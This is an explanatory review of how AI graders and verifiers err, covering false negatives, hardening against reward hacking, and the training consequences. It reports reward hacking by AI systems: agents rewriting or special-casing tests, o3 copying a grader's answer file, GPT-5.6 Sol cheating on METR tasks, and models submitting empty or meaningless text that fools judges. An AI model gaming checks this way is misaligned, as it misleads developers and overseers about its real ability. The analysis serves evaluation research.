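The more freedom a task allows, the more correct outcomes a designer has to anticipate. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked the agent to write a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. An agent that saved a correct script elsewhere failed. Some designers also check that the agent used certain tools in a certain order. Anthropic finds this too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that designers didn't anticipate, and it advises grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took.

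Anthropic also describes several METR tasks where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude models lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

Another of Anthropic's examples is less clearly a grader error. In τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 had to help a simulated customer book a flight. It used a loophole in the policy to get the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had thought possible, and was marked as failing. Anthropic regards this as a better solution for the user, but whether the grader was right depends on which task the designers meant, and they would have to decide that. The failure was a false negative if the task was to help the customer within the written rules, but if it was to apply the policy as the airline meant it, exploiting a loophole looks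 more like reward hacking, and the failure was deserved.

### Replies in another variety of English

Wording alone can also affect a grade. A reward model is an AI grader that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new replies, usually to train a chatbot. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models handle African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used rules to convert the prompts and replies from mainstream English into this dialect. They then checked whether the models still scored the better reply higher.

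All 17 models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly preferred a reply that refused to answer. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the reply "1234".

Both replies were in the same variety of English, so this result shows only that the models judge African American Language less reliably. To test whether they also mark it down, a second comparison had them score the same reply in each variety. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with standardised differences from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.8 conventionally counts as large). They also preferred a mainstream reply when the question was in African American Language.

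But the preference was not consistent in text that people had written. Mire and colleagues repeated the second comparison with 2,365 pairs, mostly Twitter posts with human translations into mainstream English. Six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American Language version and two showed no significant preference. The rule-based conversion may therefore be responsible for part of the original effect. Students who speak African American Language rated an earlier set of texts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The Twitter posts are not an ideal test either, because they don't answer a question, unlike the replies that reward models learn from. The study is good evidence that a change of form can reverse a reward model's judgement, but weaker evidence that reward models give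 low scores to African American Language as people actually write it.

### Why the problem grows with ability

Even if a grader's error rate stays the same, its errors make up a larger part of the recorded failures as AI systems improve. Suppose a system gets a share *p* of its tasks right, and the grader rejects a share *β* of correct outputs but never accepts a wrong one. The recorded failures are the system's own mistakes, 1 − *p*, plus the correct outputs that the grader rejected, *βp*. The grader's share of the recorded failures is therefore

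*βp* / (1 − *p* + *βp*)

The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs when the grader rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Outputs that are correct | Recorded failures | Correct outputs among them | Grader's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,100 | 100 | 1% |
| 50% | 5,250 | 250 | 5% |
| 80% | 2,400 | 400 | 17% |
| 95% | 975 | 475 | 49% |
| 99% | 595 | 495 | 83% |

When a system is right half the time, about one in twenty of its recorded failures is a grading error, so someone who reads through them may conclude that the grader is fine. When a system is right 95% of the time, the same grader's errors account for nearly half of the recorded failures. The share rises partly because there are more correct outputs to reject, but mainly because the system makes far fewer mistakes of its own. If the grader also passes some wrong outputs, the share is even higher.

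The formula also reconciles the two figures for *TinyV*. The language model in that study was right about 86% of the time, so when the verifier rejected one in ten of its correct answers, those rejections made up 38% of the model's recorded failures.

The error rate may also rise with ability, if more capable systems more often solve tasks in ways the designers did not expect. The best evidence is CORE-Bench. When its developers built the benchmark, the best systems scored about 20%, and few grading problems were apparent. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the developers' own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task. Anthropic's guide reports that the score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and a switch to a less constrained scaffold.

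*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the developers' account, separates the effect of the scaffold from that of the grading. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. Correcting the grading therefore produced only about a third of the improvement, but grading errors caused most of the failures that remained after the scaffold change, since correcting them reduced failures from 22% of tasks to 5%.

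The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those results predicted. If the three results were identical, the range had no width, and a tiny numerical difference counted as an error. Some task descriptions also had more than one valid reading. Opus 4.5 often used a correct technique that differed slightly from the one the developers had in mind, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. After checking by hand, the developers accepted its answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online. They concluded that many grading errors appear only when capable agents attempt the tasks. This is one benchmark and one model, so it does not show that the error rate generally rises with ability.

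The effect of a grader's errors also depends on whether they are random or concentrated in particular tasks. If a grader rejects a random 5% of correct outputs, a capable system that tries again will usually pass. But if 5% of the tasks have tests that no reasonable solution can satisfy, trying again doesn't help, and no system can score above 95% without guessing or remembering what the tests require. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task repeatedly over many attempts and never passes, the problem is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model.

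OpenAI describes the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified as extremely difficult or impossible to pass. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best AI system had scored at the time of the audit.

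## Does hardening an AI grader make it reject more correct work?

Hardening can make an AI grader reject more correct work, but the experiments that come closest to isolating its effect found a small increase or none. Most of the false negatives in the previous section had a different cause. For example, the programmers who wrote the tests that required a function called `get_annotation` were checking their own fix, not trying to stop gaming. A false negative is due to hardening only if preventing it would allow some gaming again.

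To measure how much more correct work a hardened grader rejects, a laboratory has to compare the same grader before and after hardening. It can mark one fixed set of outputs with both versions, check independently which outputs are correct, and count the correct ones that only the hardened version rejects. But a fixed set doesn't show how an AI system would respond to the new rule, so the laboratory also has to run or train the same system under both versions. Hugging Face compared two graders on the same outputs when it re-marked its leaderboard, but the old grader's narrow format was apparently just how it read answers, not a defence against gaming.

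Suppose 60% of a system's outputs are correct. A lenient grader accepts 20% of the wrong outputs and rejects 2% of the correct ones. After hardening, it accepts 2% of the wrong outputs but rejects 15% of the correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs.

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 588 | 510 |
| Correct but rejected | 12 | 90 |
| Wrong but accepted | 80 | 8 |
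| Wrong and rejected | 320 | 392 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 88% | 98% |
| Correct but rejected, as a share of all outputs | 1.2% | 9% |

The grader now rejects more than seven times as many correct outputs as before. A laboratory would miss this if it looked only at accepted outputs, which clearly improve, or only at overall accuracy, which barely changes because the number of errors goes from 92 to 98.

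Whether hardening the grader is worthwhile depends partly on how often the system's outputs are correct. Here the laboratory blocks 72 wrong outputs and loses 78 correct ones. If only 20% of outputs were correct, it would block 144 and lose 26. If 90% were correct, it would block 18 and lose 117. At these error rates, hardening reduces total mistakes only when fewer than about 58% of outputs are correct. A laboratory may still prefer the hardened grader above that point if accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

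### Rigid and flexible verifiers

Rigid verifiers for mathematics show roughly the pattern in the example. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs that compare answers by fixed rules. The researchers had language models solve problems from four training datasets and used GPT-4o to decide which answers matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with nearly all of them. When the programs graded a strong open model's answers, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset.

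A language model acting as verifier can recognise many of these answers. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a small language model rechecks whatever the rules reject, much as TinyV does. A model trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are difficult to verify.

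More flexible verifiers were also easier for the system in training to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small verifier to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of training against this verifier, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The system had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted. A verifier can therefore make fewer false rejections and false acceptances on ordinary answers and still be easier to game.

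*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines the same danger in smaller experiments. In some runs, the verifier accepted more outputs over time while fewer of them were correct. In others, both numbers rose throughout. A laboratory that leaves a verifier lenient to protect honest outputs may therefore end up with fewer correct ones.

The 14% does not measure how much more correct work a grader rejects when it is hardened against gaming, because the rigid programs are not hardened versions of the flexible ones. They reject "3 hours" when the reference is "180 minutes" because nobody wrote a rule for converting the units, and a better rule could fix that without helping anyone who submits nonsense.

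Some flexible verifiers also resist gaming. Huang and colleagues attacked one called xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. None of the six main types of attack succeeded more than 1.1% of the time. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. It also recovered 78% of the correct answers that the rules had missed. Another verifier, general-verifier, recovered 86% but accepted up to 28.5% of the attacks. The two also differ in size and training, so the eight-point difference in recovered answers doesn't isolate the effect of robustness.

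### The same judge before and after hardening

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, come much closer to a before-and-after test. They found that many AI judges accept replies with no content, even when given the reference answer. One widely used open model accepted such replies about two thirds of the time. They discovered the flaw when a system they were training stopped solving problems and began submitting only a few generic words, which its judge kept rewarding.

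The existing judge Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 marked answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a new judge from the same base model on those answers plus 20,000 more, all marked as wrong. Each added answer was only the first sentence of a solution, cut off before it reached any result. They recognised that the extra negative examples might make the new judge reject answers too readily, so they also tested both judges on ordinary answers.

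| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Empty replies accepted, average | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Empty replies accepted, worst case | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Agreement with human markers (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.00% | 94.45% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 82.50% | 84.40% |

If macro F1 is defined in the usual way, the hardened judge rejected slightly fewer correct answers than the original on VerifyBench-Hard. Accuracy alone can't show this, since in the worked example it barely moved while false negatives multiplied. But Zhao and colleagues also report macro F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers with equal weight, and it rose from 78.42 to 80.98. Together, accuracy and macro F1 allow only two possibilities. Correct answers that the judge accepted rose either from 19.5% to 21.0% of all answers or from 63.0% to 63.4%.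 The VerifyBench figures are too close together to show whether the hardened judge rejected more or fewer correct answers there.

Hardening caused few additional rejections of correct work, probably because the added examples don't resemble honest work. A correct answer contains a result, and none of the 20,000 openings did, so the judge could learn to reject them without becoming stricter about anything else. The original judge was also fairly robust, and the test covers only one family of attacks. Hardening against subtly wrong answers might lead to more rejections of correct work, because those answers look much more like correct ones.

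Zhao and colleagues also tried withholding the question, so that the judge was given only the reply and the reference answer. With this change, the open model mentioned above accepted 2.8% of empty replies on one set of mathematics problems, down from 78.7%. They recommend this for mathematics but caution that in general reasoning a judge often needs the question. For example, it can't check an answer such as "the second one" without the list of options.

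### Restricting what the agent can reach

A laboratory can also change what the agent has access to instead of changing the grader. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how this affects gaming and legitimate performance. They altered the tests in 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks to contradict the task description. Since no honest solution can pass these tests, every pass must come from gaming. They also ran the same AI systems on the original tasks.

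When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and stopped agents from rewriting the tests, but it didn't stop them from writing code that works only for the cases tested.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that hardening can hurt honest agents, though some of the lost passes may have come from gaming. An agent that can see the tests can game the original tasks too. An AI monitor flagged some passing solutions to those tasks, and most of the flagged solutions that Zhong and colleagues examined were gaming.

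Hiding tests also makes badly designed tests more harmful. An agent that can read the tests will see that they import `get_annotation`, but otherwise it has to guess the name. If it guesses wrong, the false negative results from both the hiding and the bad design, and the laboratory could prevent it either by showing the tests or by writing better ones. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so agents can't read them to avoid the faults that OpenAI's audits found.

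Other restrictions lowered performance less. Limiting agents to one submission, rather than allowing several with feedback after each failure, lowered the average pass rate on the original tasks from 83% to 80% and gaming on the impossible ones from 38% to 33%. On a separate set of programming problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's gaming from 92% to 1%, with no statistically significant change in performance on the original problems. Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and report a faulty task, which reduced GPT-5's gaming from 54% to 9% with a relatively small drop in performance, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's gaming much less.

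Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that a different set of restrictions reduced gaming without lowering task success. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and processing data. The grader recomputed each result where the agent couldn't interfere, and a separate check of the agent's actions looked for gaming, so a run could be both correct and gamed. Simple restrictions on the environment reduced gaming from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%.

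In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. When the file was gone, the same agent did the work and solved the task. An honest agent doesn't need that file, but an honest programmer does use tests to find mistakes. This difference probably explains why hiding tests did measurable harm and Thaman's restrictions did not. Hiding tests has the same drawback as giving likes little weight when ranking a social network's pages. However, Thaman's result provides little evidence about stricter marking, because the standard for a correct answer stayed the same.

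The method of hardening also matters in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several ways of suppressing reward hacking. All of them brought it below 20%, but only two preserved legitimate performance. One penalized the system whenever it was caught gaming, and the other removed gamed examples from the data used before reinforcement learning. Both require some way to identify gamed outputs, and a laboratory that could do this perfectly would have little need for a hardened grader.

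### The cost of convincing a verifier

An AI system may also have to give up some accuracy to satisfy a robust verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The model writing the solutions, called the prover, earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier then learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the process was repeated.

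In theory, this is a Stackelberg game like the one between Jury and Contestant, with the verifier moving first. Kirchner and colleagues prove that its ideal solution is complete, meaning the helpful prover always finds the correct answer and the verifier accepts it, and sound, meaning the verifier rejects every incorrect solution. In theory, then, the verifier can reject all incorrect work without rejecting the helpful prover's correct work. However, the proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, which real models can't.

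In practice, the model trained to convince the verifier stayed readable but was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. The second model's solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check one often misjudged it. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference in accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the model trained to convince the verifier and 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

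The model lost those 20 points because it got fewer final answers right. A separate program checked the answers, so the loss doesn't count correct answers that the verifier rejected. In the admissions example, this is closer to an applicant who spends so much time on presentation that the work itself suffers.

It is also doubtful that the verifier's robustness caused the loss. Kirchner and colleagues restarted the prover from the same point in every round, and the only planned change between rounds was the data used to train the verifier. As the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover became more accurate, whereas its accuracy should have fallen if robustness were the cause. However, the prover also trained for longer in later rounds, because the sneaky role took longer to succeed, and this confounds the comparison. One model also played both roles, and Kirchner and colleagues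 suspect that learning to deceive interfered with learning to help.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss of accuracy by training one model only to solve problems correctly and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right. Accuracy was 56.9% after rewriting, because the second model almost always kept the original answer. Their version of the earlier method got only 22.3%, though they suggest it might have done better if its prover had been allowed to reason before writing its proof. The models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Even so, the result shows that a system can produce solutions a verifier can check with almost no loss of accuracy, though it requires running a second model.

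### When the system cheats on some tasks

A strict rule about cheating can change a system's measured ability more than any marking standard. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

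| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if it leaves those runs out, and 70% if it counts cheating as success. METR would like to know how often the model would have succeeded had it worked honestly all ten times.

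Counting the four cheating runs as failures understates the model's ability if it took a shortcut on a task it could have done, as o3 did in Thaman's example. Counting them as successes treats skill at exploiting the test as skill at the task. Leaving them out gives the right answer only if the model would have solved half of them, the same share as in the other six. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out overstates its ability. Excluding cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

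All three rules also depend on detecting the cheating. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms, all borderline. If cheating counts as failure, a false alarm can turn an honest success into a failure, and a missed cheat can pass as a success. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught only 42–65% of the cheating on the more complex tasks.

A lenient rule can push honest systems down a ranking without rejecting any of their work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication,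 although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Does social burden apply to AI graders?

A search found no work that applies social burden to AI graders. The nearest match, *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), studies people who ask language models how to improve their chances with a classifier, so the AI is an adviser and people still bear the burden. Applying the theory from the earlier sections to strict AI graders is therefore an inference, and it does not hold in several respects.

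Social burden has to fall on somebody, but when a verifier rejects a correct proof, it isn't obvious who that is. The developer may spend more on computing, and users may get a worse model, but neither is comparable to the money a borrower spends or the time a student spends. The idea of a deserving agent also changes. One AI system produces both correct and incorrect outputs, so only its correct outputs deserve to pass, and an output can't choose how to respond to the rule.

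Even if a laboratory could quantify the effort each change takes, the minimum effort needed to pass might be a poor measure of burden. A system with a correct solution only has to rename a function to pass the pylint tests, so its burden by Milli and colleagues' definition would be close to zero. Yet it fails because it lacks the name the tests require. The borrowers and applicants in the theory usually know what the rule requires but find it hard to meet, whereas an AI system could often meet the requirement easily but lacks the information about what it is.

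The trade-off theorem doesn't apply here either. It covers an institution that moves a threshold along a single scale without new information about the agents. A laboratory that raised the score an output needs from an AI judge would be in a similar position, and should expect to reject some correct outputs it would otherwise accept. But Zhao and colleagues gave their judge new examples, and Thaman removed a shortcut. Neither change moves a threshold along a single scale, so the theorem gives no reason to expect more false negatives from them.

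Wrongful rejections do an additional harm in training that the theory leaves out. When a verifier supplies the reward, rejecting a correct solution can teach the system to stop producing solutions of that kind, whereas a university that wrongly rejects an applicant doesn't make the applicant any less able.

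## Do strict graders favour systems that are already strong?

A strict grader slows learning in both weak and strong AI systems, and there is little evidence that it slows weak ones more. It more clearly favours systems whose correct answers are already in the form it accepts. Both effects occur in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model using a verifier's verdicts on its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that most openly available reasoning models were trained with this method.

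### Learning from groups of attempts

In the usual version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. To score an attempt, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to natural selection.

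Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and the verifier accepts both. Each correct attempt scores 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the correct attempts, the other's score rises to 2.65. The rejected attempt scores −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so the model learns to avoid a correct solution.

If all eight attempts at a problem get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that is right 2% of the time produces at least one correct answer, and so has something to learn from, in 15% of its groups. If its grader starts rejecting half of all correct answers, that share falls to 8%. For a model that is right 50% of the time, the same change reduces the share of useful groups from 99% to 90%. The weaker model therefore loses about half of its useful groups and the stronger one about a tenth.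 A laboratory can bring the weaker model back to 15% by giving it 16 attempts per problem, which takes twice the computation.

However, counting groups exaggerates the stronger model's advantage, because many of its groups contain correct attempts that the grader has rejected, and training makes those attempts less likely. A better measure of how strongly training pushes a model towards correct answers is the total score of the correct attempts in an average group. By this measure, the strict grader removes 49% of the push for the weaker model and 45% for the stronger one.

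The table also includes a model that is right 90% of the time and a lenient grader that accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. The last two columns show how much of the push remains compared with an error-free grader.

| Attempts that are correct | Groups with mixed verdicts, accurate grader | Groups with mixed verdicts, strict grader | Push remaining, strict grader | Push remaining, lenient grader |
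|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 8% | 51% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% | 99% | 40% | 53% |

With an accurate grader, the model that is right half the time gets about nine times as much push per group as the model that is right 2% of the time. The strict grader raises this to about ten times. Most of the stronger model's advantage therefore comes from the training method, which can only reinforce successes that occur.

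The strict grader does the most damage to the model that is right 90% of the time, because more than four in five of the answers it rejects from that model are correct. It also produces more mixed groups, but in the extra ones all eight answers are correct and the rewards differ only because of grading errors. The lenient grader does the most damage to the weakest model, whose answers are nearly all wrong but often rewarded. When the two graders make errors at the same rate, strictness does less harm than leniency to models that are right less than half the time, and more harm to those that are right more often than that.

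These figures assume that errors are random, but Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. A model rarely solves its hardest problems, so training with such a verifier would discard many of the few successes the model could learn from and steer it towards what it can already do. However, a stronger system solves more hard problems, so it would have more correct answers rejected. The study did not test the verifier in training, so it does not show which system would be held back more.

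### Pass-or-fail rewards

If verifiers gave partial credit, a group of eight wrong attempts would rarely all receive the same reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, explain that many laboratories use pass-or-fail rewards to reduce gaming of the verifier, which makes these rewards a form of hardening. The paper does not elaborate, but pass-or-fail rewards probably help because partial credit would reward a system for every small change that makes a wrong answer look better.

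Strict grading, like other forms of hardening, has a drawback, because a model that gets most of a problem right earns no more than one that gets nothing right. Cai and colleagues point out that rejecting correct answers deprives the model of information and slows its learning, while accepting wrong ones rewards patterns it can exploit.

Their two corrections leave the verdicts alone and change how training uses them. The backward correction requires estimates of the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). It replaces each reward *r* with

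(*r* − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, an accepted answer earns 1.29 after the correction and a rejected one earns −0.14. A correct answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, as they would with a perfect grader. When errors are common, the correction divides by a small number, so the rewards become large and training becomes erratic.

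The forward correction requires only the false negative rate (FNR). It gives each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected answer a weight of FNR − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. The grader accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, or zero. A wrong answer has an average weight of −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

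Neither correction shows which rejected answers were correct. The usual group scoring would also cancel both, because it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 lead to the same scores as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore do not standardise the corrected values within each group. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, regard a correction of this kind as effectively a change in the learning rate, the size of each training step.

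To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues recheck some of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based grader accepts 400 of 1,000 answers. The laboratory sends a random 60 of the 600 rejected answers to TinyV, the small verifier that Xu and colleagues built, and TinyV accepts six. This suggests that the grader wrongly rejected 60 answers in all, so the estimated false negative rate is 60 out of 460 correct answers, or 13%. The estimate assumes that the rule-based grader never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV's decisions are right.

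They trained four models this way and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based grader | AI judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
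| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |

If wrongful rejections mainly held back weak models, correcting for them should help the weakest model most. Compared with the rule-based grader alone, appeals and the forward correction together added 1.4 points (a 9% gain) for the Llama model, which started lowest, and 2.4 points (5%) for the DeepSeek model, which started highest. The answer depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages, and four models that differ in many other ways are too few to settle it.

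The table also supports strict grading. All four models did better when trained with the rule-based grader than with the AI judge, and the Llama model did worse after training with the judge than before. But the judge's leniency may not be the only cause of its worse results, because it also rejected more correct answers. In a check of 500 answers, the judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones. The rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones. Appeals without the correction gave worse results than the plain rule for three of the models. Some of the answers that TinyV reinstated may have been wrong.

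In another experiment, a grader's errors left a model worse than it was before training. Cai and colleagues simulated a grader that rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training with this grader lowered the average of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the forward correction, the same model reached 31.9%. Because the grader made both kinds of error, the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from rejecting correct answers in unusual formats.

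### How one correct method displaces another

Even a small difference in acceptance can decide which correct method survives training. Suppose a model has two correct ways of solving a type of problem and uses them equally often. The grader accepts 98% of solutions by the familiar method and 60% of those by the unusual one. In a standard model of learning called exponential weights, each step multiplies a method's weight by *e* raised to the step size times its average reward. With a step size of 0.1, the ratio between the two methods after 100 steps is

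*e*<sup>0.1 × (0.98 − 0.60) × 100</sup> = *e*<sup>3.8</sup> ≈ 45

The familiar method then has about 98% of the share. The acceptance rate has risen from 79% to 97%, although every answer was correct from the start. A laboratory that looked only at the reward would see an 18-point improvement.

This idealised calculation assumes fixed acceptance rates and leaves out both chance variation in small groups and anything a model might carry over from one method to the other. But the updating rule is not arbitrary, since Rad and colleagues derive the same form for a version of training that penalises large changes from the current model.

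Rad and colleagues also prove mathematically that correct methods can disappear even when the grader makes no mistakes. In their model of group-based training, a correct method gains ground on the others only if its share of correct answers is larger than the sum of all the squared shares. If two methods have shares of 60% and 40%, that sum is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52, so the 60% method grows and the other shrinks. Whichever correct method is most common at the start eventually displaces all the others. They do not test this result in their experiments. A strict grader puts unusual methods at a further disadvantage.

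Experiments show that models stop using forms of answer that a grader rejects. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect verifier to which they deliberately added errors. One version of the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. The models first stopped using the formatting, then learned to solve the sums, and eventually did about as well as with the perfect verifier.

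In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Both models still improved, after a longer delay. The rule restricted how they could present answers, but the experiment does not show that it deprived them of any method for solving problems.

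Cai and colleagues also report how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which allows an indirect check. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 47.5% of a set of 500 problems with one attempt and 62.8% with eight. After training with the rule-based grader, it solved 69.4% with one attempt and 69.6% with eight. Extra attempts now added almost nothing, which suggests that the model's attempts at each problem had become very similar.

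Wrongful rejections do not seem to be the main cause, since the figures with appeals and the forward correction were about the same, at 68.6% and 69.8%. Not every model narrowed in this way. For the DeepSeek model on the same problems, the benefit of eight attempts over one grew from 2.8 to 7.9 points with the rule-based grader. These figures count problems solved, so they would not show whether a model solved the same problems by fewer methods.

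### When strictness is the safer mistake

Rad and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems and randomly changed some of the verdicts. Each row of the table is an average over five runs, which used groups of eight attempts and were tested on 594 separate problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

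| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Test problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever the grader accepted a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. When the grader accepted equal shares of both, the model barely changed, and when it accepted a larger share of wrong answers, the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. A grader that rejected 70% of correct answers was better than one that accepted 70% of wrong ones.

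In Rad and colleagues' theory, random grading errors affect how fast a model learns but not the level it eventually reaches, as long as the grader's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate. If the gap between the rates is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect grader. The runs were too short to confirm that the models would all reach the same level. By the end, the model trained with the strictest grader had gained 3.2 points, compared with 8 for the model trained with the perfect grader.

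The advantage of strictness in this experiment may also depend on how weak the model was. According to the formula in Rad and colleagues' theory, rejecting 70% of correct answers slows learning less than accepting 70% of wrong ones when the model is right less than half the time, but slows it more once the model is right more than half the time. This matches the calculation for groups of eight above. A laboratory might therefore do well to start with a strict grader and reduce wrongful rejections as the model improves, if this does not invite gaming.

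This experiment doesn't include gaming because a model can't learn to exploit random errors. Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors, which depend on what an answer looks like. With a perfect verifier, their two models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. Systematic false negatives delayed this improvement, much as random errors did, but systematic false positives often stopped it.

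One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one. By about training step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models produced. Almost all attempts in a group then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing to learn from and stopped improving.

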